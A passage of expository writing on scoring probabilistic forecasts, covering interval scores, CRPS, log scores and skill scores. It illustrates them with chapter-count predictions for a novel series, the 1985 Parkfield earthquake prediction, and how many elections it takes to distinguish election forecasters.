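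The interval score adds the width of an interval to a penalty for missing. For an interval from *l* to *u* and an outcome *y*, it is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\times\big(\text{distance by which } y \text{ falls outside } [l,u]\big)$$

where α is the probability that the interval leaves out, so α is 0.2 for an 80 per cent interval and the multiplier is 10. Lower scores are better. Suppose the outcome is 13. The 80 per cent interval [0, 20] contains it and scores 20, its width. The interval [6, 12] misses by 1 and scores 6 + 10 × 1 = 16. The narrow interval gets the better score even though it missed.

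That result depends on how small the miss was. At an outcome of 13.4 the two intervals would tie, and at 16 the narrow one would score 46. Suppose that outcomes follow a bell curve centred on 10, for which [0, 20] is the correct 80 per cent interval. The wide interval would then score about 27 on average, while [6, 12] would contain only 30 per cent of outcomes and score about 43. The narrow interval can still easily get the better score in a backtest with only three scores, because its large misses may not have happened yet.

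The multiplier makes the interval score proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster considers slightly raising the upper end of an 80 per cent interval. The width would grow by the amount of the increase, but the penalty would fall by ten times that amount if the outcome lies above the interval. The change therefore improves the expected score only if the forecaster thinks the chance of such an outcome is more than one in ten. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best interval leaves out a tenth of the probability on each side.

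In Gneiting and Raftery's simulation, the interval score gave the right ranking. The intervals calculated from the true distribution had an average score of 9.55, against 10.64 for those that sometimes shrank to a point and 16.09 for a fixed interval that ignored the current state of the series. (They reverse the sign, so that higher is better.)

When instalments differ greatly in size, the largest can dominate the total. Qin and Andriushchenko deal with this by taking logarithms of the outcome and both ends of the interval before scoring. That would not work for Vale's chapter counts, because many are zero and zero has no logarithm.

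### Two scores for a whole distribution

An 80 per cent interval leaves out most of the information in a predictive distribution. The log score uses the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, or of the probability density for a continuous outcome. A forecaster gets no credit for probability placed near the outcome but not on it.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes distance into account:

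$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}\big)^2dx=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the probability that the forecast gives to outcomes no greater than *x*, $\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}$ is 1 when *x* is at least the outcome *y* and 0 otherwise, and *X* and *X′* are two independent draws from the forecast. The second form is easier to interpret. It is the average distance between the forecast's draws and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws. A lower score is better.

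If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error, so a forecaster can compare a full distribution with the rule that repeats the last value in the same units. For the nine characters in Vale's test on book 3, that rule had an average error of 2.4 chapters, so the model would have needed an average CRPS below 2.4 to beat it.

The log score and the CRPS are both proper, but they treat one bad miss differently. Catelyn has no chapters in 999 of Vale's 1,000 simulated versions of book 6 and nine chapters in the other. If she narrated exactly one chapter, a log score calculated from those simulations would be minus infinity, because none of them has that result, and no success with the other characters could make up for it. The CRPS for her would be about 1, a modest error. FluSight, a forecasting contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, avoided infinite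 scores by raising any log score below −10 to −10. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, note that the score is then no longer proper.

Bracher and colleagues also give an example in which the two approaches favour different forecasts of a case count. One forecast has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, and the other has an average of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. The outcome is 190, far above both averages. The log score is better for the lower, wider forecast (−9.37 against −9.69, where higher is better), because its longer tail gives slightly more probability to 190. A weighted combination of interval scores that approximates the CRPS is better for the higher, narrower forecast (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better), because more of that forecast lies close to 190. If the count were the number of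 hospital beds needed, a planner who prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 128 beds with the narrower forecast and 118 with the wider one. Bracher and colleagues conclude that the choice of score should depend on the consequences of different errors, and that the log score may suit cases where a single misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

The choice of score also affects the penalty for excess width. The table below gives expected scores when outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the forecast has the right centre but possibly the wrong spread. The log score has its sign reversed, so lower is better in all three score columns.

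| Forecast's standard deviation | Coverage of 80% interval | Interval score | CRPS | Log score, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 80% | 3.51 | 0.56 | 1.42 |
| 2 (too wide) | 99% | 5.16 | 0.66 | 1.74 |
| ½ (too narrow) | 48% | 4.44 | 0.61 | 2.23 |

The interval score and the CRPS penalise a forecast that is twice the proper width more than one that is half the proper width, while the log score penalises the narrow forecast much more. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) proves more general versions of this result for the log score and the CRPS and finds the same effects in data on Covid-19 deaths, temperatures and retail sales.

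An experiment on real weather forecasts shows how much the choice of score can matter. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure, each based on five computer simulations that tended to agree too closely. They multiplied the spread of the simulations by various factors to find which gave the best average score. The best factor was 2.41 by the log score and 1.62 by the CRPS. They also tried an improper score, the probability density at the outcome without the logarithm. Its best factor was 0.05, which would have cut the spread to a twentieth when it was already too small.

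A forecaster who tries several scores can probably find one that makes the model look good. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, found that the measures researchers use to evaluate uncertainty estimates often conflict, and they warn of cherry-picking. The forecaster should choose the score before running the backtest, for the same reason that they should choose the number of instalments in the first fit beforehand.

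### Comparing a score with a baseline

A CRPS of 2 chapters is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the characters were to predict. A skill score expresses the result relative to a baseline. For scores where lower is better and a perfect forecast scores zero, it is

$$\text{Skill}=1-\frac{\text{model's average score}}{\text{baseline's average score}}$$

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that matches the baseline, and negative for one that is worse. In the invented series 10, 12, 15, 15, 19, the straight line had an average error of 1.61 and the baseline, repeating the last value, had an average error of 2.33, so the line's skill was 0.31.

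Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Dividing by the baseline's score gives extra weight to outcomes that the baseline predicts well, so a forecaster can score better by moving the forecast towards the baseline's. For one common score, this advantage becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, but a backtest on five instalments has only three rounds. Subtracting the baseline's score avoids the problem, because the forecaster cannot influence the amount subtracted. Subtraction also works for the log score, which has no natural zero. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the informed forecaster's average log score was better by 0.34, which means it gave the outcomes about 1.4 times as much probability density on average.

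A fair comparison of intervals needs a baseline that has intervals too. For wind speed, Gneiting and colleagues centred the baseline forecast on the last known value and based its spread on the 19 most recent errors of such forecasts. Five novels would supply only four such errors per character, but a forecaster can pool the errors across characters.

The changes between books 1 and 2 give a benchmark for the test on book 3. The chapter counts of Vale's nine characters changed by 15, 4, 2, 5, 0, 1, 5, 6 and 6. Eight of the nine changes were no larger than 6, so a rough 80 per cent interval for book 3 is the count in book 2 plus or minus 6, cut off at zero. These intervals contain all nine outcomes, so their average interval score equals their average width, 11.2 chapters. To beat this crude method, Vale's model would have needed narrower intervals on average, with few and small misses.

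### Why intervals are wide

An interval may be wide because the outcome itself varies, because there are too few data to estimate the model, or because the prior is vague. Wibbeke and colleagues distinguish variability inherent in the data, which more data cannot reduce, from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model can reduce.

A prediction interval can be wide because of variability alone. Suppose we knew that Jon Snow would appear in the next book and that his long-run average was 8.4 chapters. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution, as Vale assumes, the 80 per cent interval would still run from 5 to 12 chapters. Only a different model or additional information, such as a leaked table of contents, could narrow it.

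Having few data widens the prediction interval in a simple model where instalments vary around a constant average in a bell curve and the forecaster must estimate both the average and the spread. After two instalments, the standard 80 per cent interval is on average 2.3 times as wide as it would be if the forecaster knew both. The ratio falls to 1.5 after three instalments, 1.3 after four and 1.2 after five. Most of the extra width after two instalments arises because a single difference between two values gives a very poor estimate of the spread.

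A vague prior makes this worse, because only the data can then narrow the interval. Vale's test on book 3 used an extremely vague prior and data from just two books. A forecaster can estimate how much each cause contributes by rerunning the forecast twice, first with the parameters fixed at their best estimates, which leaves only the variability, and then with a more informative prior. If a reasonable change of prior greatly narrows the interval, the original width came mostly from the forecaster's choice to leave knowledge out. Baio made this kind of complaint about Vale's model.

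A backtest fits the model to fewer instalments than the real forecast does, so its intervals are usually wider. In the simple model above, fits to two, three and four instalments give intervals about 40 per cent wider on average than the interval for the sixth. The straight line in the invented series behaves similarly at the last two origins. Its 80 per cent interval for the fifth value, from a fit to the first four, runs from 14.7 to 20.3. The interval for the sixth, from a fit to all five, runs from 18.2 to 22.8. The width falls from 5.7 to 4.5 even though the estimated scatter around the line is the same in both fits.

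More data does not always narrow the interval. The same line fitted to only three values has an interval 4.6 wide, which is misleadingly narrow because those three happen to lie almost exactly on a line. Adding the fourth value, which lies further from that line, widens the interval.

Vale's backtest used 18 counts and the real forecast used 120, so the intervals for book 3 are a poor guide to the width of those for book 6. Anyone can measure the sharpness of the book 6 forecast directly, without waiting for the novel. Its calibration is harder to judge, because the only available outcomes come from the backtest, which tested the weaker fit.

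### Forecasts with two peaks

Some of Vale's intervals for book 6 are wide because the forecast has two peaks, which correspond to the model's two states, off stage and on stage. The model gives Sansa Stark a 37.7 per cent chance of no chapters, only a 3.4 per cent chance of exactly one, and a second peak at three. Her 80 per cent interval runs from 0 to 7 and contains 93 per cent of the simulated books. Vale's summary in Significance, "either 0 or 3–7 chapters", covers 82 per cent and leaves out the unlikely values of 1 and 2.

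No single number summarises such a forecast well. Zero is the most likely single value, but Vale points out that this is misleading because there is a 62 per cent chance of at least one chapter. The average, 2.9, is close to the second peak and does not reflect the large chance of no chapters.

The interval score doesn't measure whether the two peaks are right, because the interval from 0 to 7 scores 7 whether Sansa has no chapters, one or five. The log score and the CRPS do, to different degrees. The table compares Vale's forecast for Sansa with a Poisson forecast that has the same average and a single peak.

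| Sansa's chapters | Vale's forecast: probability | Vale's forecast: CRPS | Single peak: probability | Single peak: CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7% | 1.32 | 5.4% | 1.97 |
| 1 | 3.4% | 1.07 | 15.8% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 9.3% | 1.46 | 9.5% | 1.38 |

If Sansa has no chapters, Vale's forecast scores better on both measures. If she has one, the single-peaked forecast has a much better log score, because it gave that outcome nearly five times as much probability as Vale's did. The two forecasts have almost the same CRPS in that case, because the CRPS gives credit for probability close to the outcome, and much of Vale's probability is on zero, only one chapter away.

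Gneiting and Raftery consider this sensitivity to distance particularly desirable for forecasts with several peaks. That is reasonable if an error of one chapter matters little. It is less convincing if the main question is whether a character is still in the story, because zero chapters and one chapter are then opposite answers. In that case, the forecaster could score the probability of at least one chapter separately from the number of chapters.

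### Failure or honest ignorance

People who regard a wide interval as a failure can argue that readers want to learn something from a forecast. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a forecast sharp only if its intervals are shorter on average than those of a naive baseline. A complicated model that fails this test adds nothing for its users, however good its coverage. Vale's own verdict on book 3 was similar.

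A wide interval may accurately reflect how little the forecaster knows. After only two books, the data did not justify narrower intervals from Vale's model. Proper scores support reporting the wide interval, because forecasters who report narrower intervals than they believe will score worse on average.

*Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) separates uninformative forecasts from miscalibrated ones. It splits the expected interval score into the score of a baseline that uses the same long-run interval every time, minus a gain for informative forecasts, plus a penalty for miscalibration. A well-calibrated forecaster who knows little has little gain and no penalty, so they do about as well as the baseline. An overconfident forecaster can do worse than the baseline. Three instalments are too few to estimate these parts reliably, but the split shows that a wide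 interval is not a fault in itself.

The fairest way to judge a wide interval is to ask whether someone with the same information could have given a narrower one that was still calibrated. Vale's model failed on book 3 if its intervals did worse than the crude intervals based on the last count. If no simple method could have done better, its intervals accurately reflected the uncertainty.

A wide interval can still guide a decision when all or nearly all the values inside it lead to the same choice. Suppose the 80 per cent interval for the next large earthquake on a fault runs from 5 to 60 years from now. Engineers designing a bridge to last a century should assume that it will have to survive an earthquake, because the interval leaves only a 10 per cent chance that the next one will take longer than 60 years. The same interval is useless for planning an evacuation. Other decisions depend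 on the probability of a single event. If strengthening an old bridge costs a tenth of the loss that it would prevent, it is worth doing whenever the chance of an earthquake during the bridge's remaining life is above 10 per cent. The forecaster only needs to know whether the chance is above that level, and even a very wide distribution may be enough to show this.

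## What happened when six earthquakes were used to predict the seventh?

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the San Andreas fault near Parkfield, a hamlet in central California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. On 5 April 1985 the US Geological Survey (USGS) announced that state and federal panels had accepted a forecast by American seismologists of another between 1985 and 1993. According to USGS, the forecasters gave their confidence as 95 per cent. The seventh earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than a decade after the forecast period ended.

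### How the window became so narrow

The date came from a straight line. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, numbered the earthquakes from 1 to 6 and fitted a line to the dates of five of them, leaving out number 5, the earthquake of 1934. If *I* is an earthquake's number and *T* its date in years, the line is

$$T = 1836.2 + 21.7\,I$$

This puts the seventh earthquake at the start of 1988, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.2 years either side. The five earthquakes that Bakun and Lindh used all fall within about a year and a half of the line, but the 1934 earthquake came a decade too early to fit it. The 1966 earthquake fits because it came 44 years after the 1922 one, which is almost exactly twice the average interval.

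Bakun and Lindh had a physical reason for the omission. In their model, stress on the fault builds at a constant rate, and an earthquake must happen when it reaches a fixed limit. Another shock can occasionally set the earthquake off early, but the earthquake can never be late. They suggested that a magnitude 5 shock 55 hours earlier had triggered the 1934 earthquake when the stress was only about halfway to the limit. They conceded that they could not explain why this had happened only in 1934.

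Refitting the line with all six dates changes the forecast to early 1983, plus or minus 16.6 years. Leaving out one earthquake had made the window less than a third as wide. Even the wider window would have closed at the end of 1999, nearly five years before the seventh earthquake.

In a note at the end of the paper, Bakun and Lindh call the significance of their 95 per cent interval "extremely limited given the small sample size". They also give two other probabilities for an earthquake by the spring of 1993, 67 per cent from a separate analysis of long-term probabilities and 31 per cent if earthquakes strike at random times with the same average rate.

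### The objections before 2004

In *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, Savage (1993) objected to the two-sided interval, which leaves out 2.5 per cent of the probability at each end. The early end was in 1982, and by 1985 everyone knew that the earthquake had not happened yet. Savage therefore preferred a one-sided interval, which leaves out 5 per cent at the late end only. Under the forecast's own assumptions, that interval ended in October 1991, so the forecast was already doubtful more than a year before the official window closed.

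Savage mainly objected to the omission of the 1934 earthquake. In *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (1991), Savage estimated that a "less-contrived" forecast would have given a probability of about 60 per cent, plus or minus 20, for an earthquake between 1985 and 1993. Savage also argued that an earthquake soon after the deadline would not justify the original reasoning, because simpler hypotheses would explain it better.

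Even an earthquake inside the window would have been weak support, because a forecast of 95 per cent makes that outcome only 1.6 times as probable as a forecast of 60 per cent does. A miss is more informative, because it is eight times as probable under the 60 per cent forecast as under the 95 per cent one.

The window closed at the end of 1992 without the predicted earthquake. "The assumptions that went into our hypothesis were wrong," John Langbein, the last scientist in charge of the experiment, told the Los Angeles Times for *Lessons of a Quake That Didn't Happen* (1993). The experiment had cost about $20 million by then. A year later, Roeloffs and Langbein wrote in *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California* that the studies behind the 95 per cent figure now appeared over-simplified.

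### What came in 2004

The 2004 earthquake had a magnitude of 6.0 and broke the expected section of the fault, but it differed from its predecessors in other ways. According to the California Integrated Seismic Network (CISN), the ruptures of 1922, 1934 and 1966 travelled from northwest to southeast, while the 2004 rupture travelled from southeast to northwest. A magnitude 5 foreshock preceded the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes by 17 minutes, but the 2004 earthquake had no such foreshock.

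Whether the eventual earthquake counts as a late success depends on what the forecasters had predicted. Although the forecast was precise about the date, Kagan, Jackson and Geller (2012) complain in *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884* that the published descriptions of the expected earthquake agreed only on the fault, the neighbourhood and a magnitude of about 6. They reckon that any earthquake between magnitude 5.5 and 7.5 with a rupture longer than 20 kilometres would arguably have matched at least one of the descriptions.

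Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, go further and argue that the 2004 earthquake could have been expected under a simple null hypothesis. Kagan (1997), in *Statistical Aspects of Parkfield Earthquake Sequence and Parkfield Prediction Experiment*, had tested a hypothesis of this kind, in which earthquakes strike at random times and their sizes follow the Gutenberg–Richter relation. Under that relation, small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a regular proportion everywhere, so Parkfield would have no special magnitude 6 earthquake that keeps returning. Kagan and colleagues support this with the earthquakes that instruments recorded around Parkfield from 1967 to 2005, whose sizes fit the relation with no surplus at magnitude 6.

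This evidence is weaker than it looks. At a rate of one every 22 years, a 39-year record would contain only about two magnitude 6 earthquakes, so one fewer is a small shortfall. Kagan's 1997 paper also put the yearly chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more below 1 per cent. At that rate, the chance of one between the 1985 forecast and September 2004 was under 18 per cent. The 2004 earthquake is consistent with the null hypothesis, but the null hypothesis did not predict it well either.

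Bakun and several colleagues still thought after 2004 that the timing of the Parkfield earthquakes may not be random. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report this view and the reply from Jackson and Kagan, who suspect that choosing earthquakes by magnitude made their timing look regular. Harris and Arrowsmith accept that the simple recurrence models failed. In one of these models, a fault is ready to break again once it has made up the slip of the last earthquake, and measurements showed that the fault at Parkfield had done so long before 2004.

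### Why short sequences look regular

In December 1992, three weeks before the deadline, the geophysicist Steven Ward gave a more general explanation, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Odds of Quake Put Too High, 3 Scientists Say*. He said that a sequence of fewer than about ten earthquakes usually seems more regular than it is. He put the true probability of an earthquake from 1985 to 1993 at 32 per cent, almost the same as Bakun and Lindh's figure for earthquakes at random times.

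Seismologists measure irregularity by aperiodicity, the standard deviation of the intervals between earthquakes divided by their average. It is 0 for evenly spaced earthquakes and 1 for earthquakes at random times. For random events, the square of the aperiodicity calculated from *n* intervals averages *n*/(*n*+1). With five intervals that is 0.83 instead of 1, so short sequences look slightly too regular on average.

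Chance variation between sequences matters more. The five intervals at Parkfield up to 1966 have an aperiodicity of 0.33, and random events would produce five intervals at least that regular about 1.5 per cent of the time. Seismologists chose Parkfield partly because it looked regular, and one such sequence among several dozen fault sections would be no surprise. The 1.5 per cent figure would be fair evidence against pure chance only if Parkfield had been the only place examined. Kagan argued in 1997 that such selection from the available catalogues could explain the pattern.

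The seventh earthquake did not settle whether the sequence is regular. Adding its interval raises the aperiodicity to 0.38, but six intervals that regular are about as improbable under pure chance as the original five were. The sequence may well be somewhat regular, but much less so than the 1985 window required.

Ward's group simulated the fault, which let them generate as many earthquakes as they needed. In *How Regularly do Earthquakes Recur?*, Ward and Goes (1993) concluded that earthquakes there recur less regularly than seismologists had thought. A longer study, *Synthetic seismicity for the San Andreas fault* (1994), found that only the largest simulated earthquakes, of about magnitude 7.5 and above, were nearly periodic. These results depend on how well the simulated fault resembles the real one.

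Results from real earthquakes are similar. In *A Physically-Based Earthquake Recurrence Model for Estimation of Long-Term Earthquake Probabilities*, Ellsworth, Matthews and colleagues (1999) collected 37 series of repeating earthquakes and estimated aperiodicities from 0.11 to 0.93. They showed that 37 short series from a process with an aperiodicity of 0.5 would vary about as much, so the wide range need not mean that the faults differ. They also found that three to ten earthquakes are too few to estimate either the average interval or the aperiodicity with much confidence.

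### A backtest with every earthquake included

The exact dates make it possible to test a plainer method that omits nothing. González, Gómez and Pacheco, in *Updating Seismic Hazard at Parkfield*, give the six intervals as 24.07, 20.08, 21.02, 12.25, 32.05 and 38.25 years. Suppose that the intervals are independent draws from one normal distribution, whose average and spread the forecaster has to estimate. After *n* known intervals with average *m* and standard deviation *s*, the prediction interval for the next is

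$$m \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t-distribution and allows for the error in estimating the spread from so few values. For a 95 per cent interval it is 4.30 with three intervals, 3.18 with four and 2.78 with five. With two it is 12.7, which would have stretched the window for the 1922 earthquake from 1879, before the previous earthquake, to 1967. The backtest below therefore starts with three intervals (four earthquakes). It gives dates as decimal years, so 1934.4 is June 1934.

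| Earthquake | Date | 95% window | Width in years | 80% window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 1934.4 | 1933.5–1954.3 | 20.7 | 1939.4–1948.5 |
| Sixth | 1966.5 | 1935.9–1971.7 | 35.8 | 1944.6–1963.0 |
| Seventh | 2004.7 | 1966.6–2010.2 | 43.5 | 1976.4–2000.4 |

All three 95 per cent windows contain the earthquake, the first by less than a year, but they are so wide that they are nearly useless for predicting a date. The first is almost as wide as the average interval of 22 years. The third is twice as wide as that interval, starting within two months of the 1966 earthquake and ending 44 years later.

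The 80 per cent windows miss all three. If the model were right, that would happen less than 1 per cent of the time, so a model can be poor even if its windows have perfect coverage at another level. The windows missed because each new interval fell well outside the range of the earlier ones. The first three intervals lie within four years of each other, but the fourth was much shorter and the fifth and sixth were much longer. The estimated standard deviation rose from 2.1 years to 5.0 and then 7.2, which widened the windows.

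Some of the assumptions are doubtful. A normal distribution allows negative intervals, which are impossible, and the average interval may be changing. The list of earthquakes may also be uneven, because a Californian seismic network recorded only two of the first six. Anyone who runs this test today also knows all seven dates before choosing the model.

The result also depends on whether the model restarts its count after each earthquake. The interval method does, while Bakun and Lindh's line treats the earthquakes as scattered around a fixed timetable. In the same backtest, with no earthquake left out, the line misses twice at the 95 per cent level. Its window for the fifth earthquake opens in 1935.2, nine months after the event, and its window for the seventh closes in 1999.9. The fifth earthquake, which Bakun and Lindh set aside, would have been the first reasonable test of the line, and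 the line would have failed it.

### The precise window and the wide one

A forecaster in 1985 who used the interval method and allowed for the quiet years since 1966 would have given a 55 per cent probability of an earthquake in the official window of 1985 to 1993, close to Savage's estimate. The same forecaster would have been 95 per cent confident of an earthquake by early 2008. That forecast would have been right, but a county could not have kept emergency crews on alert for 23 years.

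González, Gómez and Pacheco (2005), in *The occupation of a box as a toy model*, propose turning on an alarm 14.8 years after each earthquake and leaving it on until the next. Applied to the six known intervals, this rule misses only the 1934 earthquake and keeps the alarm on for 42 per cent of the time. A random alarm that was on for as long would miss more than half of the earthquakes, so the rule has some value. However, González and colleagues tuned it on the same six intervals, and before the 2004 earthquake the alarm would have lasted more than 23 years.

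A rough probability may be enough for planning an experiment. Harris and Arrowsmith credit the optimism of the 1980s with the dense network of instruments still running in 2004, and they call that year's earthquake the best recorded in the world at the time. A 55 per cent chance of an earthquake within eight years might have justified the same instruments, but it is hard to know whether the panels would have paid for them.

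USGS is now preparing for the eighth earthquake. *The next M6 Parkfield Earthquake* (Hearn, 2026) lists plans that include upgraded seismometers and laser mapping of the ground, but gives no date for the earthquake. González and colleagues fitted five distributions to the six intervals and found that all of them described the data well. Around 2030, the five give a yearly probability between 8.5 and 10 per cent. The interval method from the backtest gives a 95 per cent window from 2003, a year before the seventh earthquake, to 2055.

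## How many instalments are needed to tell a good model from a lucky one?

A backtest score depends partly on luck. Two equally skilled models will rarely get the same score on three instalments, and a worse model will sometimes outscore a better one. The number of instalments needed to tell two models apart depends on how much they differ in skill and how much their scores vary from one instalment to the next.

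Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, compare a hypothetical forecaster who names the right winner in a fixed share of elections with a pundit who flips a coin. They calculate how many elections, held every four years, must pass before the forecaster has a 95 per cent chance of having made more correct calls than the pundit. To make each election as informative as possible, they assume that the forecaster's skill never changes, that the pundit knows nothing of the forecaster's predictions, and that successive elections are independent.

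| Share of elections the forecaster calls correctly | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The 75 per cent row matches the record of FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting website that had named three of the last four winners. After one election, a forecaster with that skill has a 37.5 per cent chance of being ahead of the pundit, a 12.5 per cent chance of being behind and a 50 per cent chance of being level. The chance of being ahead rises to 60 per cent after three elections and 66 per cent after four.

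The wait is 96 years partly because the coin-flipping pundit's score also varies by luck. A coin is known to be right half the time on average, and a 75 per cent forecaster has a 95 per cent chance of beating that average after only nine elections. However, the size of a lead is better evidence of skill than the lead alone. After 24 elections, one coin-flipper would be ahead of another about 44 per cent of the time, so a lead is only about twice as likely for the 75 per cent forecaster as for someone with no skill.

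Separating two skilled forecasters takes much longer. Grimmer and colleagues suppose that the favourite's true chance of winning every election is 89 per cent, FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020, and that a perfect forecaster always gives that probability. They use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). To have a 95 per cent chance of a better score, the perfect forecaster needs seven elections against someone who always says 50 per cent, but 647 elections, or 2,588 years, against someone who always says 85 per cent. It takes this many elections because 89 per cent scores better than 85 per cent only if the favourite wins more than 87 per cent of the time, the halfway point between the two forecasts. In ten elections that means at least nine wins, which has a probability of 70 per cent.

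The paper reports the same results for the average absolute error, but this can't be right. The 89 per cent forecaster beats the 85 per cent one on that measure whenever the favourite wins more than half the time, and a forecaster who says 100 per cent beats both. Absolute error is not a proper score for probabilities, so the figure of 2,588 years applies only to the Brier score.

Calibration is just as hard to check. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, consider ten independent events, each forecast with a probability of 70 per cent. The standard error of the success rate is 14 percentage points, so five to nine successes would be consistent with a calibrated forecaster.

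A single instalment can still count heavily against a model that was very confident and wrong. Some forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 99 per cent chance of winning in 2016, which left a 1 per cent chance that she would lose. A forecast that gave her a 70 per cent chance of winning put 30 times as much probability on her loss.

### Fifty states are not fifty tests

Election forecasters also predict the winner of each state, which seems to give them 50 outcomes per election instead of one. Grimmer and colleagues show why this helps less than it seems to. Suppose a forecaster has the same chance of being right in each of N states, over T elections. Let σ² be the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, and ρ the correlation between the results in any two states in the same election. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is

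$$\text{Var}=\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{NT}+\frac{\sigma^2\rho}{T}$$

More states shrink the first term but do nothing to the second. With one election, 50 states and ρ = 0.5, the terms are 0.01σ² and 0.5σ². They add up to 0.51σ², which is the variance that 1/0.51, or 1.96, independent results would give. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size. For one election it is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

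and it can never exceed 1/ρ. Replacing the 50 states with 3,000 counties at the same correlation would raise it from 1.96 to 2.00. In practice ρ would probably rise too, because neighbouring counties share even more of their errors than states do.

Nobody knows the true correlation, so 0.5 is only an illustration. At 0.1, the 50 states would be equivalent to 8.5 independent results. But the correlation is very unlikely to be zero, because polls that miss one party's supporters tend to miss them in many states at once. The formula also overstates the evidence, because it treats every state as equally hard to predict. Many states vote the same way every time, so calling them correctly shows little skill.

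Gelman and colleagues also point out that backtesting on ten past elections does not give 500 independent data points. They add that FiveThirtyEight once published a calibration chart that used hundreds of thousands of predictions. Most of these were forecasts of the same few races on different days, in only a few election years.

The formula applies to any instalment that supplies several outcomes. At a correlation of 0.1, the nine characters in Vale's test on book 3 provide as much information as five independent outcomes, and at 0.5 they provide as much as 1.8. Such a correlation arises when one decision affects several characters, as in book 4, where Martin's decision to divide the story caused the rule that repeats the previous book's counts to fail for five characters at once.

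Grimmer and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation. They assumed that FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, including its correlations between states, was exactly right and drew 1,000 elections from it. They then counted how many elections it took to distinguish the model's record from that of each of four rivals at the conventional 95 per cent level.

| Rival forecast | Elections needed, scoring state probabilities | Elections needed, scoring electoral votes |
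|---|---|---|
| The Cycle, by Rachel Bitecofer | 17 | 529 |
| The Economist | 21 | 302 |
| PredictIt, a betting exchange | 22 | 33 |
| FiveThirtyEight's forecast from 2016 | 14 | 29 |

The middle column uses the Brier score and the last column uses squared error. Using the state probabilities cuts the number of elections needed for The Cycle from 529 to 17, which is still 68 years. Every election in the simulation is also a rerun of 2020, so it doesn't test how the forecasts handle changes in the voters or the polls. And a better score on the states doesn't guarantee a better national forecast, because a few large, close states decide who wins.

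### Scoring the vote share instead of the winner

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who has worked on The Economist's forecasts, agreed that there are too few elections to rank good forecasters but thought the comparison with a coin went too far. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (Gelman, 2024) argues that counting winners discards most of the information. Ronald Reagan won about 60 per cent of the two-party vote in 1984, and a model that predicted a landslide deserves more credit than one that only named the winner. Close elections pose a different problem, because a forecaster who gives each candidate an even chance gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. Before the 2024 election, the New York Times polling average put the candidates within a point of each other in six swing states, as *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) recounts.

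Grimmer and colleagues replied that a forecaster who had been right 85 per cent of the time since 1980 could not be shown to be better than a coin-flipper until 2028, and that beating a better-informed pundit would take longer. Gelman answered that this again scored only who won. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight, whose comments Gelman published, pointed out that coin-flipping leaves out predictable results, such as Wyoming always voting Republican, and suggested a tougher baseline in which each state votes as it did last time.

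The forecast errors that Grimmer and colleagues list make it possible to test Gelman's objection. FiveThirtyEight's final forecasts of the two-party vote share missed by 0.20, 0.70, 0.80 and 1.75 percentage points in the four elections from 2008 to 2020. Someone who predicted a tie every time would have missed by 3.7, 2.0, 1.1 and 2.3 points. FiveThirtyEight was closer in all four elections, by an average of 1.4 points, and the standard deviation of the four leads is 1.5. If leads are independent and follow a bell curve with average *m* and standard deviation *s*, the number of elections needed for a 95 per cent chance of being ahead overall is about

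$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\,s}{m}\right)^2$$

That works out to three elections here, compared with 24 for a forecaster who picks the right winner 75 per cent of the time. Gelman's objection therefore seems correct when a good poll-based forecast is compared with a baseline that uses no information.

The same method gives a very different answer for two serious forecasts. Political scientists also predict elections from "fundamentals" such as economic growth, usually weeks or months ahead. The average of their forecasts missed by 2.07, 1.32, 0.59 and 0.09 points in the same four elections. FiveThirtyEight did better in 2008 and 2012 and worse in 2016 and 2020, and its average lead was 0.16 points with a standard deviation of 1.5. The formula gives about 250 elections, or 1,000 years. Four elections give only rough estimates of the average and standard deviation, so the true number could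 easily be several times larger or smaller. But it is unlikely to be as low as a few decades unless the true gap is much wider than the record suggests.

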